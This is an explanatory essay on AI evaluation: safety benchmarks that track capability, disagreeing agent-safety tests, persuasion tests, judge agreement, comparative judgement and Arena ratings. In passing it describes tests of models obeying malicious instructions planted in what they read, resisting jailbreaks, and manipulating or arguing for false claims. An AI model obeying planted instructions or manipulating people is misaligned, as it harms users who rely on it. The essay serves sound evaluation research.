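If benchmarks with many different names all measure general capability, that construct needs a contrast too. There should be things that more capable models aren't simply better at. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for them among safety benchmarks. They gave 26 chat models of the time a capability score, the first principal component of their results on twelve ordinary benchmarks, and correlated it with safety scores. In these examples, a higher score always means a safer model:

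| What the safety benchmark rewards | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising that an act is wrong (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people would prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 0.29 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks, prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
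| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. They call it a *jangle fallacy* to assume that two tests measure different things because they have different names. They warn that developers could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, a practice they call *safetywashing*.

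The choice of formula alone can turn a safety measure into a capability measure. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose one model always has 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, while another always has 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, also rewards accuracy, so it is 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with Brier scores and 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone.

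They also found that scores on BBQ's unambiguous questions correlated with capability at 0.77, while scores on the ambiguous ones, like the question about Maria and John, correlated at −0.37. This complicates Desai and colleagues' explanation, because BBQ's link with reasoning may come mostly from the unambiguous questions, at least in older models.

WMDP's scoring treats ignorance as safe, so its negative correlation with capability means that capability and hazardous knowledge rise together. A general ranking was therefore a good guide to which of two models knew more about biological weapons, but a poor guide to which would resist a jailbreak. This fits the distinction Ren and colleagues tentatively draw between what a model knows and what it tends to do, though they insist on measuring the correlation for each new benchmark.

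### When tests of safe behaviour disagree

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety benchmarks for tool-using AI agents. Three of them had results for the same 18 models. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks for its user.

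The three rankings had little in common. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest on AgentHarm but second from last on InjecAgent. On R-Judge, it wrongly labelled 96% of the harmless records unsafe, the worst result of all. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect limited capability, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

R-Judge's usual score, F1, has a fault of its own. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its verdicts are right, because that is the share of unsafe records in the test. Its score is

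2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

which beats five of the 21 models with usable results. A ranking by F1 can therefore put a program that detects nothing above models that do tell safe records from unsafe ones.

Wang and colleagues expected the benchmarks to disagree because each tests different behaviours, and they don't treat the disagreement as evidence that any benchmark is invalid. But one score can't stand in for safety in general. On Messick and Kane's account, the fault is in that inference, not in the tests. AgentHarm did agree with a separate jailbreak test that also measures compliance with harmful requests. Their correlation was 0.72 after allowing for general knowledge, with a wide 95% interval (0.17 to 0.97).

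The audit also shows that correlations based on only a few models can be misleading. Across seven models, accuracy on R-Judge's harmless records had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. In a quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the 18, the correlation was 0.5 or stronger, whether positive or negative.

### Ability and willingness to persuade

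Tests of persuasion agree with each other far less than tests of maths and coding do. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published methods of testing persuasion and used them to rank the same fifteen models. The tasks included persuading a simulated person to eat less meat, rewriting a text to make it more convincing, and tricking another model into handing over money. Seven of the fifteen models came first on at least one method.

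Eight of the methods gave reliable scores, but the average correlation between their rankings was only 0.25. By the conversion used earlier for benchmarks, two methods would rank about 58% of pairs of models in the same order. Measurement noise explains little of the disagreement, since correcting for it raises the average correlation only to 0.29. Most of the agreement came from the weaker models. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller models that the researchers ran themselves, and zero among the five frontier models.

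One cause is that the scores mix ability with willingness. In the False Claim task, a model writes paragraphs supporting a false answer, and another model reads them and answers the question. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the falsehood in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the false answer, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. If corrections never mislead the reader, a model that argues for the false answer in 36% of its paragraphs, with a 91% success rate, would score about 33%. A model that argues for it in 88% of its paragraphs, with a 63% success rate, would score about 55% and rank well above the first model despite being less persuasive.

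When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, False Claim's average correlation with the other reliable methods rose from −0.26 to 0.38. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five methods that use honest persuasion and among the bottom two on all three reliable methods that use manipulation. A low score on a manipulation test may therefore reflect good safeguards rather than weak ability. Developers can tell which by testing a model before its final safety training, which outsiders usually can't do.

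Unwillingness doesn't fully explain the low correlations. Excluding direct refusals and empty answers raised the average correlation over all eight methods only from 0.25 to 0.34. The honest methods correlated with one another at 0.56, while the manipulative ones hardly correlated at all. But the researchers compared eighteen ways of grouping the methods, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

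*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) found even less agreement between tests of how much models manipulate when their instructions permit it. The study ranked six models in each of five settings, including bargaining, selling a product and debating before a jury. The ten correlations between pairs of settings averaged 0.055, and four were negative. The model that manipulated most in the debates manipulated least in the sales conversations.

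Zaman and colleagues take this as a sign that models have no stable tendency to manipulate, but six models are too few to support that conclusion. If the five rankings were completely unrelated, the average of the ten correlations would typically differ from zero by about 0.14, so there is no sign of agreement, but a weak common tendency remains possible. The measures also differ in kind, since the bargaining score counts lies, while the debate score depends on whether the model changes the jurors' minds, which takes skill as well as willingness to manipulate. Still, these results don't justify using a model's rank in one setting to predict its rank in another.

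## How judges who disagree on single answers produce a stable ranking

Much of what people want from an AI model, such as a research report, has no answer key, so evaluators often ask judges which of two responses is better. Judges often disagree about the same pair. Yet when evaluators add up thousands of choices, different groups of judges can rank the models in exactly the same order.

### Agreement beyond chance

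*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It can look respectable even when the judges have almost nothing in common. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) contains an example with two judges, Meg and Owen, who each sort ten items into two categories. Suppose the items are AI answers and the judges flag the ones with a serious mistake:

| | Owen passes it | Owen flags it |
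|---|---|---|
| Meg passes it | 5 | 3 |
| Meg flags it | 1 | 1 |

Meg and Owen agree on six answers out of ten. But both of them pass most answers, so they would often agree even if they flagged answers at random. Meg passes 80% and Owen 60%, so by chance they would both pass an answer 48% of the time and both flag it 8% of the time, 56% in total. *Cohen's kappa* is their agreement above chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved:

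κ = (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.09

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for anything worse. Meg and Owen are barely above chance.

*Krippendorff's alpha* also corrects for chance agreement, but estimates it from all the verdicts pooled. Meg and Owen gave 14 passes and 6 flags in total. Two verdicts drawn at random from these 20 match with probability (14 × 13 + 6 × 5) / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.558, which gives an alpha of about 0.095. The two coefficients are nearly equal here, but alpha also works with more than two judges, missing verdicts, and scores on a scale, where small differences count as less disagreement than large ones.

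Experts who compare AI answers agree with each other only somewhat more than Meg and Owen do. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 experts to compare 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, with three experts on each pair. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, compared with 50% and 25% for coin flips. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.43 overall, and was higher for reports on law (0.50) than for reports on the arts (0.35). The researchers had kept only the two best reports on each question, so these pairs were harder to separate than random ones.

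Many disagreements between judges are mild. In Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, five people compared 120 pairs of AI answers, picking a winner or calling a tie. Their alpha was 0.47, but in 63% of the disagreements one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When two people both picked a winner, their kappa was between 0.59 and 0.83. The researchers left out a sixth person who agreed less with the rest, which made these figures slightly higher.

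Lv and colleagues treat their 71.4% as a practical ceiling on how well any AI model could predict the experts' verdicts. That is right only if all the disagreements come from pairs on which experts are evenly split. If 83% of experts preferred the same report on every pair, two experts would agree about 72% of the time, but someone who always picked the more popular report would match the majority of three experts 92% of the time. Judges can therefore disagree quite often even though each usually picks the report that most of them prefer.

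### How weak votes add up

Voters can be very unreliable one by one and still give a reliable result together. Suppose each voter favours the better of two models with probability 0.55, independently of the others. Two voters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505

The majority of 1,000 votes can be right about 99.9% of the time even when agreement between judges is so low, at a kappa of 0.01, that the votes look like noise. The better model gets 550 of the votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so it would have to fall more than three standard deviations short to lose.

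The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it applies to majority votes between two options and assumes that voters are competent and independent. Competence means only being right more often than not, but independence is harder to achieve. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. For example, training all the judges with the same guide may make each of them more accurate, but is also likely to make their mistakes more alike.

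Sharing the same evidence also limits what a majority can find out. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors all hear the same witnesses. If the witnesses are misleading, a larger jury will be misled too. Similarly, if 1,000 people vote on one pair of AI answers, their votes will establish which answer people prefer, but the weaker model may have happened to write the better one. To find out which *model* people prefer, an evaluator has to spread the votes over many questions.

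### When more votes favour the wrong model

Now suppose the better model writes shorter answers, and 20% of the time a voter simply picks the longer answer. The rest of the time, voters judge as before. A vote then goes to the better model with probability 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44, and the effect of adding votes goes into reverse:

| Number of votes | Majority right, no bias | Majority right, shared bias |
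|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 44% |
| 101 | 84% | 11% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | under 0.01% |

Even with much less bias, the majority would tend towards the wrong model. This happens as soon as voters pick by length more than one time in eleven. Measuring how often voters agree would not reveal the bias, because two biased voters agree 50.7% of the time, slightly more than two unbiased ones.

Whether a preference for longer answers is a bias depends on what the evaluator means by "better". A reader who wants thorough answers may be right to prefer the longer one. Collecting more votes can't settle that question.

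A small panel can have a similar problem. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), eight models used emojis to summarise the emotion in 290 Bangla sentences, and three Bangla speakers scored every summary from 1 to 5. The speakers' alpha was 0.014, so they hardly agreed. The usual statistical analysis still showed significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. But the average number of emojis a model used accounted for 78.7% of the variation between the models' scores. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only summaries with equal numbers of emojis, the new ranking correlated at just 0.12 with the old one, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from sixth place to first.

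The preference for more emojis came mostly from one of the three speakers, and another showed no clear preference. Scoring more sentences would not have reduced that one speaker's influence. The usual analysis treats the three speakers as the only people whose opinion matters. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated them as a sample of all possible judges, none of the 28 differences was significant. They calculated that reaching a reliability of 0.8 with these sentences would take 27 judges, and that with three judges no number of sentences would be enough.

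Adding judges helps when tastes vary from person to person, because the differences tend to cancel, but it doesn't remove a bias that nearly everyone shares. An evaluator has to remove that bias another way, for example by comparing answers of the same length.

### Two groups of judges and one ranking

If judges' tastes matter, experts and crowd workers might rank models differently. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested this with MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two experts and two crowd workers judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed half the time, so Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons in which the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers agreed with each other.

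Even on these comparisons, the experts and the crowd workers gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time, counting ties, and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. But when Jha ranked the six models by each group's verdicts, the two rankings were identical. In a second collection, MT-Bench, which covers six other models, the benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of the comparisons on which each group was unanimous. Their verdicts also produced identical rankings.

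The rate in the full collection depends on how split verdicts are counted. It is 2.5% if they count as ties and 29.8% under the rule that Jha used for the main ranking, but the ranking was the same in both cases. Jha calls the 9.2% a minimum because judges tend to be unanimous on easier comparisons, but the 2.5% figure shows that this claim is too strong.

The rankings can match because most of the reversals cancel out. Suppose two groups judge 1,000 comparisons between models A and B and pick opposite winners on 92 of them. If the crowd favours A on 46 of the 92 and the experts favour A on the other 46, A wins equally often with both groups. If the split is 56 to 36, A's win rate differs by only 2 percentage points. The actual differences were about this size, with models' win rates between 2.1 points lower and 2.8 points higher among crowd workers than among experts, and a standard deviation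 of 1.9 points.

Whether changes of 2 points affect the ranking depends on how far apart the models are. The gaps between neighbouring models in MultiPref were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimated what would happen if the same range of win rates held more models, spaced evenly. The last column of the table follows from the same assumptions:

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model changes place | Average share of pairs that keep their order |
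|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 | 98% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 | 95% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 | 93% |

Jha concludes that the perfect agreement on six models is much weaker evidence than it seems. It mainly shows that the models were far enough apart, with some luck, for the judges to rank them identically. A leaderboard of twenty models would almost certainly change if the evaluator hired different judges, but most of the order would stay the same. Experts and crowd workers would still agree on 93% of pairs, a Kendall's tau of about 0.86. Nearly all the pairs that swapped would be closely matched models, on which benchmarks also disagree most.

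The exact probabilities are uncertain. Jha also got 28% by repeatedly resampling the MultiPref comparisons, and takes this match as a reason to trust the estimates for longer leaderboards. But the real models were not evenly spaced. By Jha's own estimate, the pair only 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance of at least one change in the real ranking must have been at least 38%. The match therefore looks like a coincidence. The estimates also assume that a change of judges affects each model independently, and Jha had only six models from which to estimate the size of these effects. The general pattern is much more reliable than the exact figures, because adding models to the same range shrinks the gaps between them. Models on real leaderboards are often closer together than even spacing would put them.

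Judges' disagreements cancel out only in the totals, but developers also use verdicts on single answers, for instance to check whether an AI model can stand in for human judges. Jha tried three AI judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. So whether an AI judge "agrees with humans" depends partly on which humans the developer hired.

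### Exam scripts without a mark scheme

Some education researchers use the same principle in *comparative judgement*, a method of assessment in which examiners see two pupils' scripts at a time and say which is better. A statistical model converts their choices into a scale. Examiners don't need a mark scheme or an agreed definition of what they are judging. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the idea in 1927, and Alastair Pollitt later applied it to exam scripts.

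In *The problem of assessing problem solving*, Jones and Inglis describe a trial in which 750 pupils aged 14 or 15 sat a mathematics paper of unusually open questions. Judges read pairs of scripts and decided which pupil was "most mathematically able", without seeing any marking criteria. Fifteen judges covered all the scripts, and five others separately judged 250 of them. For those 250, the two groups' results correlated at 0.86. Experienced teachers who marked the same paper with a 16-page mark scheme did only a little better, at 0.91.

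Jones and Inglis say that comparative judgement relies on the experts' "collective understanding of the construct" and doesn't require any two of them to understand it the same way. AI evaluators are in a similar position when they rank models without agreeing on what capability is. Agreement between groups of judges shows only that the ranking is reliable, so Jones and Inglis also checked it against other evidence. The ranking correlated at 0.86 with the teachers' marks and at 0.71 with the grades that schools had predicted for the pupils. The marks correlated with the predicted grades at 0.72, so by this test comparing was about as valid as marking.

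In a survey that 13 of the 20 judges answered, they said that well-structured presentation had influenced them about as much as correct mathematical vocabulary had. Judging partly by presentation might do little harm to the correlations, since good pupils may also present their work well, but it would still be unfair to a good pupil with a messy script.

### Reliability that the software creates

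Some of the highest reliability figures for comparative judgement come from adaptive software, which pairs scripts of increasingly similar estimated quality as judging proceeds. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays. Reliability is usually measured with scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the spread in the final scale reflects real differences between scripts.

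The assessment researcher Tom Bramley suspected that the pairing was raising the figure. Simulations in Bramley and Wheadon's *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015) showed that the statistic could exceed 0.8 even when the judgements were random. If examiners choose at random, every script wins about half its comparisons. But adaptive software pairs a script that was lucky at the start with other early winners. The script then wins about half of those comparisons too, and the statistical model treats this as a good result against strong opponents. The effect of the early luck therefore persists, and the scripts spread along the scale as if they differed in quality.

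*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, a paper by the method's own developers, accepts that Bramley had found a problem in the adaptive part. The problem doesn't affect the 0.86 that Jones and Inglis reported, because they correlated the results of two separate groups. Pairing can inflate the statistic, and Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma note in *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* that it may also be too high when judges have different underlying standards. A high value is therefore poor evidence that the judges share a definition.

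The same inflation appears with real essays. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher used 150 English essays that one group of examiners had compared adaptively and another in random pairs. The reported reliability was 0.97 for the adaptive method and 0.72 for random pairing, yet the scores from random pairing better predicted the pupils' results in other English assessments. A real increase in reliability should have improved the predictions.

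Random pairing also produced reasonably valid scores. They correlated at 0.80 with the average marks of 17 examiners. With a reliability of 0.72, the expected correlation would be at most about 0.85 even if comparing and marking measured exactly the same skills. The examiners who compared essays favoured long ones no more than the principal examiner did when marking.

### Is comparing easier than scoring?

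Supporters of comparative judgement often say that people are better at comparing two things than at scoring either one. A strict judge and a lenient one may give the same essay very different marks and still agree that it is better than another.

The best recent evidence for this comes from art. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique. The experts scored the paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. Kendall's W, which measures how closely several rankings match on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. With five experts per painting, two experts' rankings therefore correlated at about 0.74 on average when they compared and about 0.62 when they scored. Each expert made many comparisons per painting and gave only one score,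 but the experts still agreed more closely when comparing after the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

Benton and Gallacher, by contrast, concluded that essay scores had improved because each essay was judged some 13 times and a statistical model combined the judgements. In the random pairs, they replaced each examiner's choice with whichever essay had received the higher mark from one of the 17 markers. These artificial comparisons predicted pupils' other results about as well as the real ones. Comparing took about as long as marking every essay three times but predicted those results no better than marking every essay twice.

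The scoring scales may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Experts who score 50 paintings from 1 to 5 have to give many of them the same score, while the essay markers had a 40-mark scale. Scoring AI answers from 1 to 5 probably loses detail in the same way, though neither study tested AI answers.

Unlike comparisons, scores give some indication of how good the paintings are in absolute terms. If every painting in the collection were twice as good, the experts' comparisons would come out the same. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the comparisons to rank the paintings, and set the scale with paintings whose scores the experts agreed on.

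In *Beyond reliability*, Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026) had nine university examiners in Norway compare 107 law papers that already had ordinary grades. The reported reliability was between 0.85 and 0.89, though the software was adaptive. When the researchers reviewed papers whose grades and comparison results differed, they found signs that examiners comparing papers had often rewarded structure and readability over legal reasoning.

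The ranking also didn't show where an A ended and a B began. Course coordinators set the boundaries by looking for breaks in the scale and reading the papers on either side. For some grades, more than one boundary was defensible, and the choice could change a student's grade without changing the ranking. More than 90% of the resulting grades were within one grade of the original, but fewer than half were the same.

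## Pairwise voting arenas and what their ratings measure

The best-known use of paired comparison in AI is Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote. Researchers at UC Berkeley started it as Chatbot Arena, according to Contrary Research, and it was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes from people who already know the names don't count towards the ranking.

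Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes in its main text ranking of 22 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points. Separate rankings cover web development, search, documents, images and video.

### From votes to points

The statistics go back to Thurstone's 1927 theory, which also underlies the comparative judgement of exam scripts. Thurstone supposed that the strength of the impression an object makes on a judge varies around a typical value from one occasion to the next, and that the judge picks whichever object makes the stronger impression. The weaker object therefore wins sometimes, and how often it wins shows how far apart the two are.

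Arena uses a close relative of this theory, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each AI model *i* a strength θᵢ and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at

P(*i* beats *j*) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

where σ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory. The opponent's strength takes the place of the question's difficulty.

Arena finds the strengths by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the values that make the actual votes as probable as possible. If *y* is 1 when *i* wins a vote and 0 when *j* wins it, the fit maximises the following sum over all votes:

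Σ [*y* log σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − σ(θᵢ − θⱼ))]

At the maximum, the number of wins the formula predicts for each model equals its actual number of wins. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

Only differences between strengths affect the formula, so Arena has to choose a zero and a unit. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, report that it set the zero by fixing one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. The unit comes from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If *R* is a model's rating in points,

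P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ)/400))

A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 20-point lead means winning about 53%. In November, 20 points separated Gemini 4 Carbon from fifth-placed Claude Opus 5.5.

The formula also predicts results between models that have never been paired. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the two rating leads add up to 200 points, so A should beat C 76% of the time. This prediction could be wrong. The 427 models form 90,951 pairs, each with its own win rate, and the ratings summarise all of them with 426 independent differences.

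### A rating that defines its own construct

Arena doesn't tell voters what "better" means. One voter may reward accuracy and another a friendly tone, and voters often disagree. The rating doesn't need a definition because it estimates the chance that Arena's visitors will prefer a model's answer on the prompts they type. It is valid almost by construction as a measure of that preference, but treating it as a measure of reasoning or of skill at paid work requires further evidence. Arena's own heading for the text ranking is modest, presenting it as a ranking of which model is best at "everyday chat".

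What an arena rating measures changes when the voters or the prompts change. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models, and in May it began counting the votes from those contests. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the prompts in these contests are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. A model that is good at coding could therefore have gained points without any change in what it can do.

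Arena has to define its terms when it measures something other than votes. Since June 2026 it has also ranked AI agents, partly by events during their work, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file. One of the scores, "steerability", originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. This gave a model more chances to score the more mistakes it made, and none if it got everything right the first time. In September, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge. Voters would probably have avoided the original problem, because they can vote for a model that gives the right answer at once.

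### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

One number per model can't represent every pattern of votes. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60 votes out of 100. Each model then wins 100 of its 200 votes, 60 against one rival and 40 against the other. Equal ratings also predict 100 wins for each model, so the maximum likelihood fit rates all three equal. That fit predicts a 50% win rate in every pair, which is wrong by ten percentage points each time. More votes would make the equal ratings more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

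Pairwise votes can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, even if no voter is inconsistent. Suppose a fifth of the voters are programmers who rank the models A, B, C, a fifth are students who rank them B, C, A, and a fifth are novelists who rank them C, A, B. The remaining two fifths vote at random. Against B, A gets 40% of the votes from programmers and novelists and another 20% from the random voters, for a total of 60%. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin.

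Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, in the same work as the jury theorem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that they are part of a general difficulty. Arrow considered rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, and asked for four things:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too.
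- The collective order of A and B depends only on how individuals order those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule can meet all four conditions. Bradley–Terry ratings fail the third. A and B are level with C in the contest, but if Arena dropped C and every vote involving it, A would lead B by 70 points.

Ratings can also depend on how often each pair of models meets. If A and B had met three times as often as the other pairs, at the same win rates, A would lead B by 40 points, with C halfway between. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site reweights votes so that its choice of pairings doesn't bias the scores. In this example, weighting each pair equally would restore the three-way tie, but the order of A and B would still depend on whether C was in the ranking.

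Arrow's theorem doesn't show that real votes contain cycles. For instance, majority votes can't form a cycle if more than half of all voters rank the models in the same order. Cycles are more likely among close rivals with different strengths, such as the models at the top of Arena's ranking.

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, apply the theory of voting to collections of benchmark tasks, treating each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. They calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, the answer depended heavily on the rule for combining tasks:

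| Rule for ranking the models | Tasks needed to reach first place (median model) |
|---|---|
| Mean win rate, the average share of rivals beaten | 22 |
| Average score | 13 |
| Median score | 12 |
| Majority of tasks, pair by pair | 12 |

When all pairs of models meet equally often, Bradley–Terry ratings rank models by win rate, so the first row is the relevant one for an arena. It suggests that a developer couldn't reach the top by improving on a few kinds of prompt. But Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on one task doesn't change results on the others, whereas a more attractive style could win votes on every kind of prompt.

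### Style control and Llama 4

In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced *style control*. It adds four terms to the formula:

P(*i* beats *j*) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + β₃*x*₃ + β₄*x*₄)

Each *x* is the difference between the two answers in one feature: length, headers, bold text or list items. The fit estimates the four β values together with the models' strengths. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, β₁ is positive and accounts for that part of the models' success. If model A leads model B by 100 points, and 60 of them come from A's longer answers, style control shrinks the lead to 40 points and lowers A's predicted share of the votes from 64% to 56%.

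Style control changed the rankings near the top. On hard prompts, it put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a tie for first place with a version of GPT-4o and moved Llama 3.1 405B up to third.

Arena now applies style control to the text ranking by default, so the ratings estimate which model voters would prefer if both answers had the same length and formatting. This doesn't make them a purer measure of capability. A well-made list can make an answer clearer, so style control may remove credit that the model deserved. It also doesn't adjust for anything outside the four features, such as humour or flattery.

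The best-known dispute over style came in April 2025, when Meta advertised that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second on LMArena. Meta had earned that rank with an experimental version tuned for conversation, and it released a different version to the public. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's open-source rating software, includes sample ratings that place the experimental version between Grok 3 Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash. By November 2026, newer models had pushed Grok 3 Preview down to 158th and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 161st. The released Maverick was 260th, about a hundred places below them.

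The votes for the experimental Maverick were genuine, and it was the better model at pleasing Arena's visitors. The mistake was to treat its rating as that of another model with nearly the same name. Arena now requires developers who want a public score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release, and it removes the model if the two differ.

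### Private testing and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Later the same month, Singh and colleagues criticized Arena more broadly in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They objected that a few companies could test many variants in private and publish only the best result. Meta, for example, had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also found that companies with proprietary models received more of Arena's data than developers of open models did, which helped those companies tune their models to Arena's voters. Arena had also retired many models without telling their developers, which made the rankings less reliable.

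Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if all the variants are equally good. A model with 823 votes in Arena's October ranking without style control had a margin of error of ±21 points, or a standard error of about 11. The luckiest of 27 equally good variants would on average score about two standard errors too high, which is more than 20 points and enough to cover the gap between fifth and first place in November. If the variants differ, some of the gain is real, because the company has found the one that voters like best.

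Arena disputed the paper. In its *FAQ*, Arena defends private testing by arguing that companies already test many variants privately, and that doing so on Arena gives the public a say in which ones go forward. The rules allow every developer to test several variants, which answers the charge of favouritism, but a company that can afford to build 27 variants still gains more than a laboratory that can afford one.

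Arena has since changed its methods. In July 2025 it began keeping a public log of these changes and introduced a new scheme for reweighting votes. In September 2025 it began filtering out people with anomalous voting patterns. It also now marks a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until the model has received enough new votes after release. The new votes correct for luck in picking the best of 27 results, but they don't remove any real gain from tuning a model to voters' tastes. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

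The new contests within ordinary chats revealed two more biases in 2026. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena corrected for both by adding a term for each to the formula, as it does for style.

Part of the original complaint still applies. As of April 2026, Arena still shared private results and test conversations with developers to help them improve their models, so a company that tests more variants learns more about what Arena's voters like.

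### How two votes can change the leader

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they could remove to change which model ranked first. Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. In historical data from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes (0.003% of the total) changed the top-ranked model.

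Huang and colleagues found that removing two votes could change which model ranked first, but the top two must have been practically tied. If two models have 3,000 votes each, removing two votes can change the gap between them by only about half a point. Huang and colleagues also looked for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, and removing two at random would rarely have had the same effect. The finding is a good reason to ignore headlines about which model is first by a point, but it doesn't cast doubt on a lead of 100 points.

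Rankings from MT-Bench, a smaller collection of comparisons, were more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully written prompts explain this. Using AI judges instead of people made no consistent difference. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a few hundred fake votes were enough to change the top of the ranking. This is a more practical danger than the loss of two real votes.

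Arena reports some of this uncertainty. The top ten models in its default text ranking had margins of error of 3 to 10 points, and each was listed with a range of possible ranks. For the model in seventh place, that range was third to fourteenth.

### Agreement with the Epoch Capabilities Index

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) is mainly about academic papers that test outdated models. To check whether the choice of capability scale would affect its results, the study compared Arena's ratings with the ECI, which uses no votes. Across 53 models on both scales in April 2026, the Pearson correlation was 0.934 (95% interval 0.889 to 0.962) and the rank correlation was 0.918.

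By the conversion used earlier for benchmarks, a rank correlation of 0.918 means that the two scales agree on the order of about 88% of pairs of models, compared with 77% for two typical benchmarks. This agreement is impressive because the methods have so little in common. A leaked test question could raise a model's ECI but would hardly help it with Arena's voters, and a charming tone, which may win votes, does not improve a maths score. The broad order of models is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of either method.

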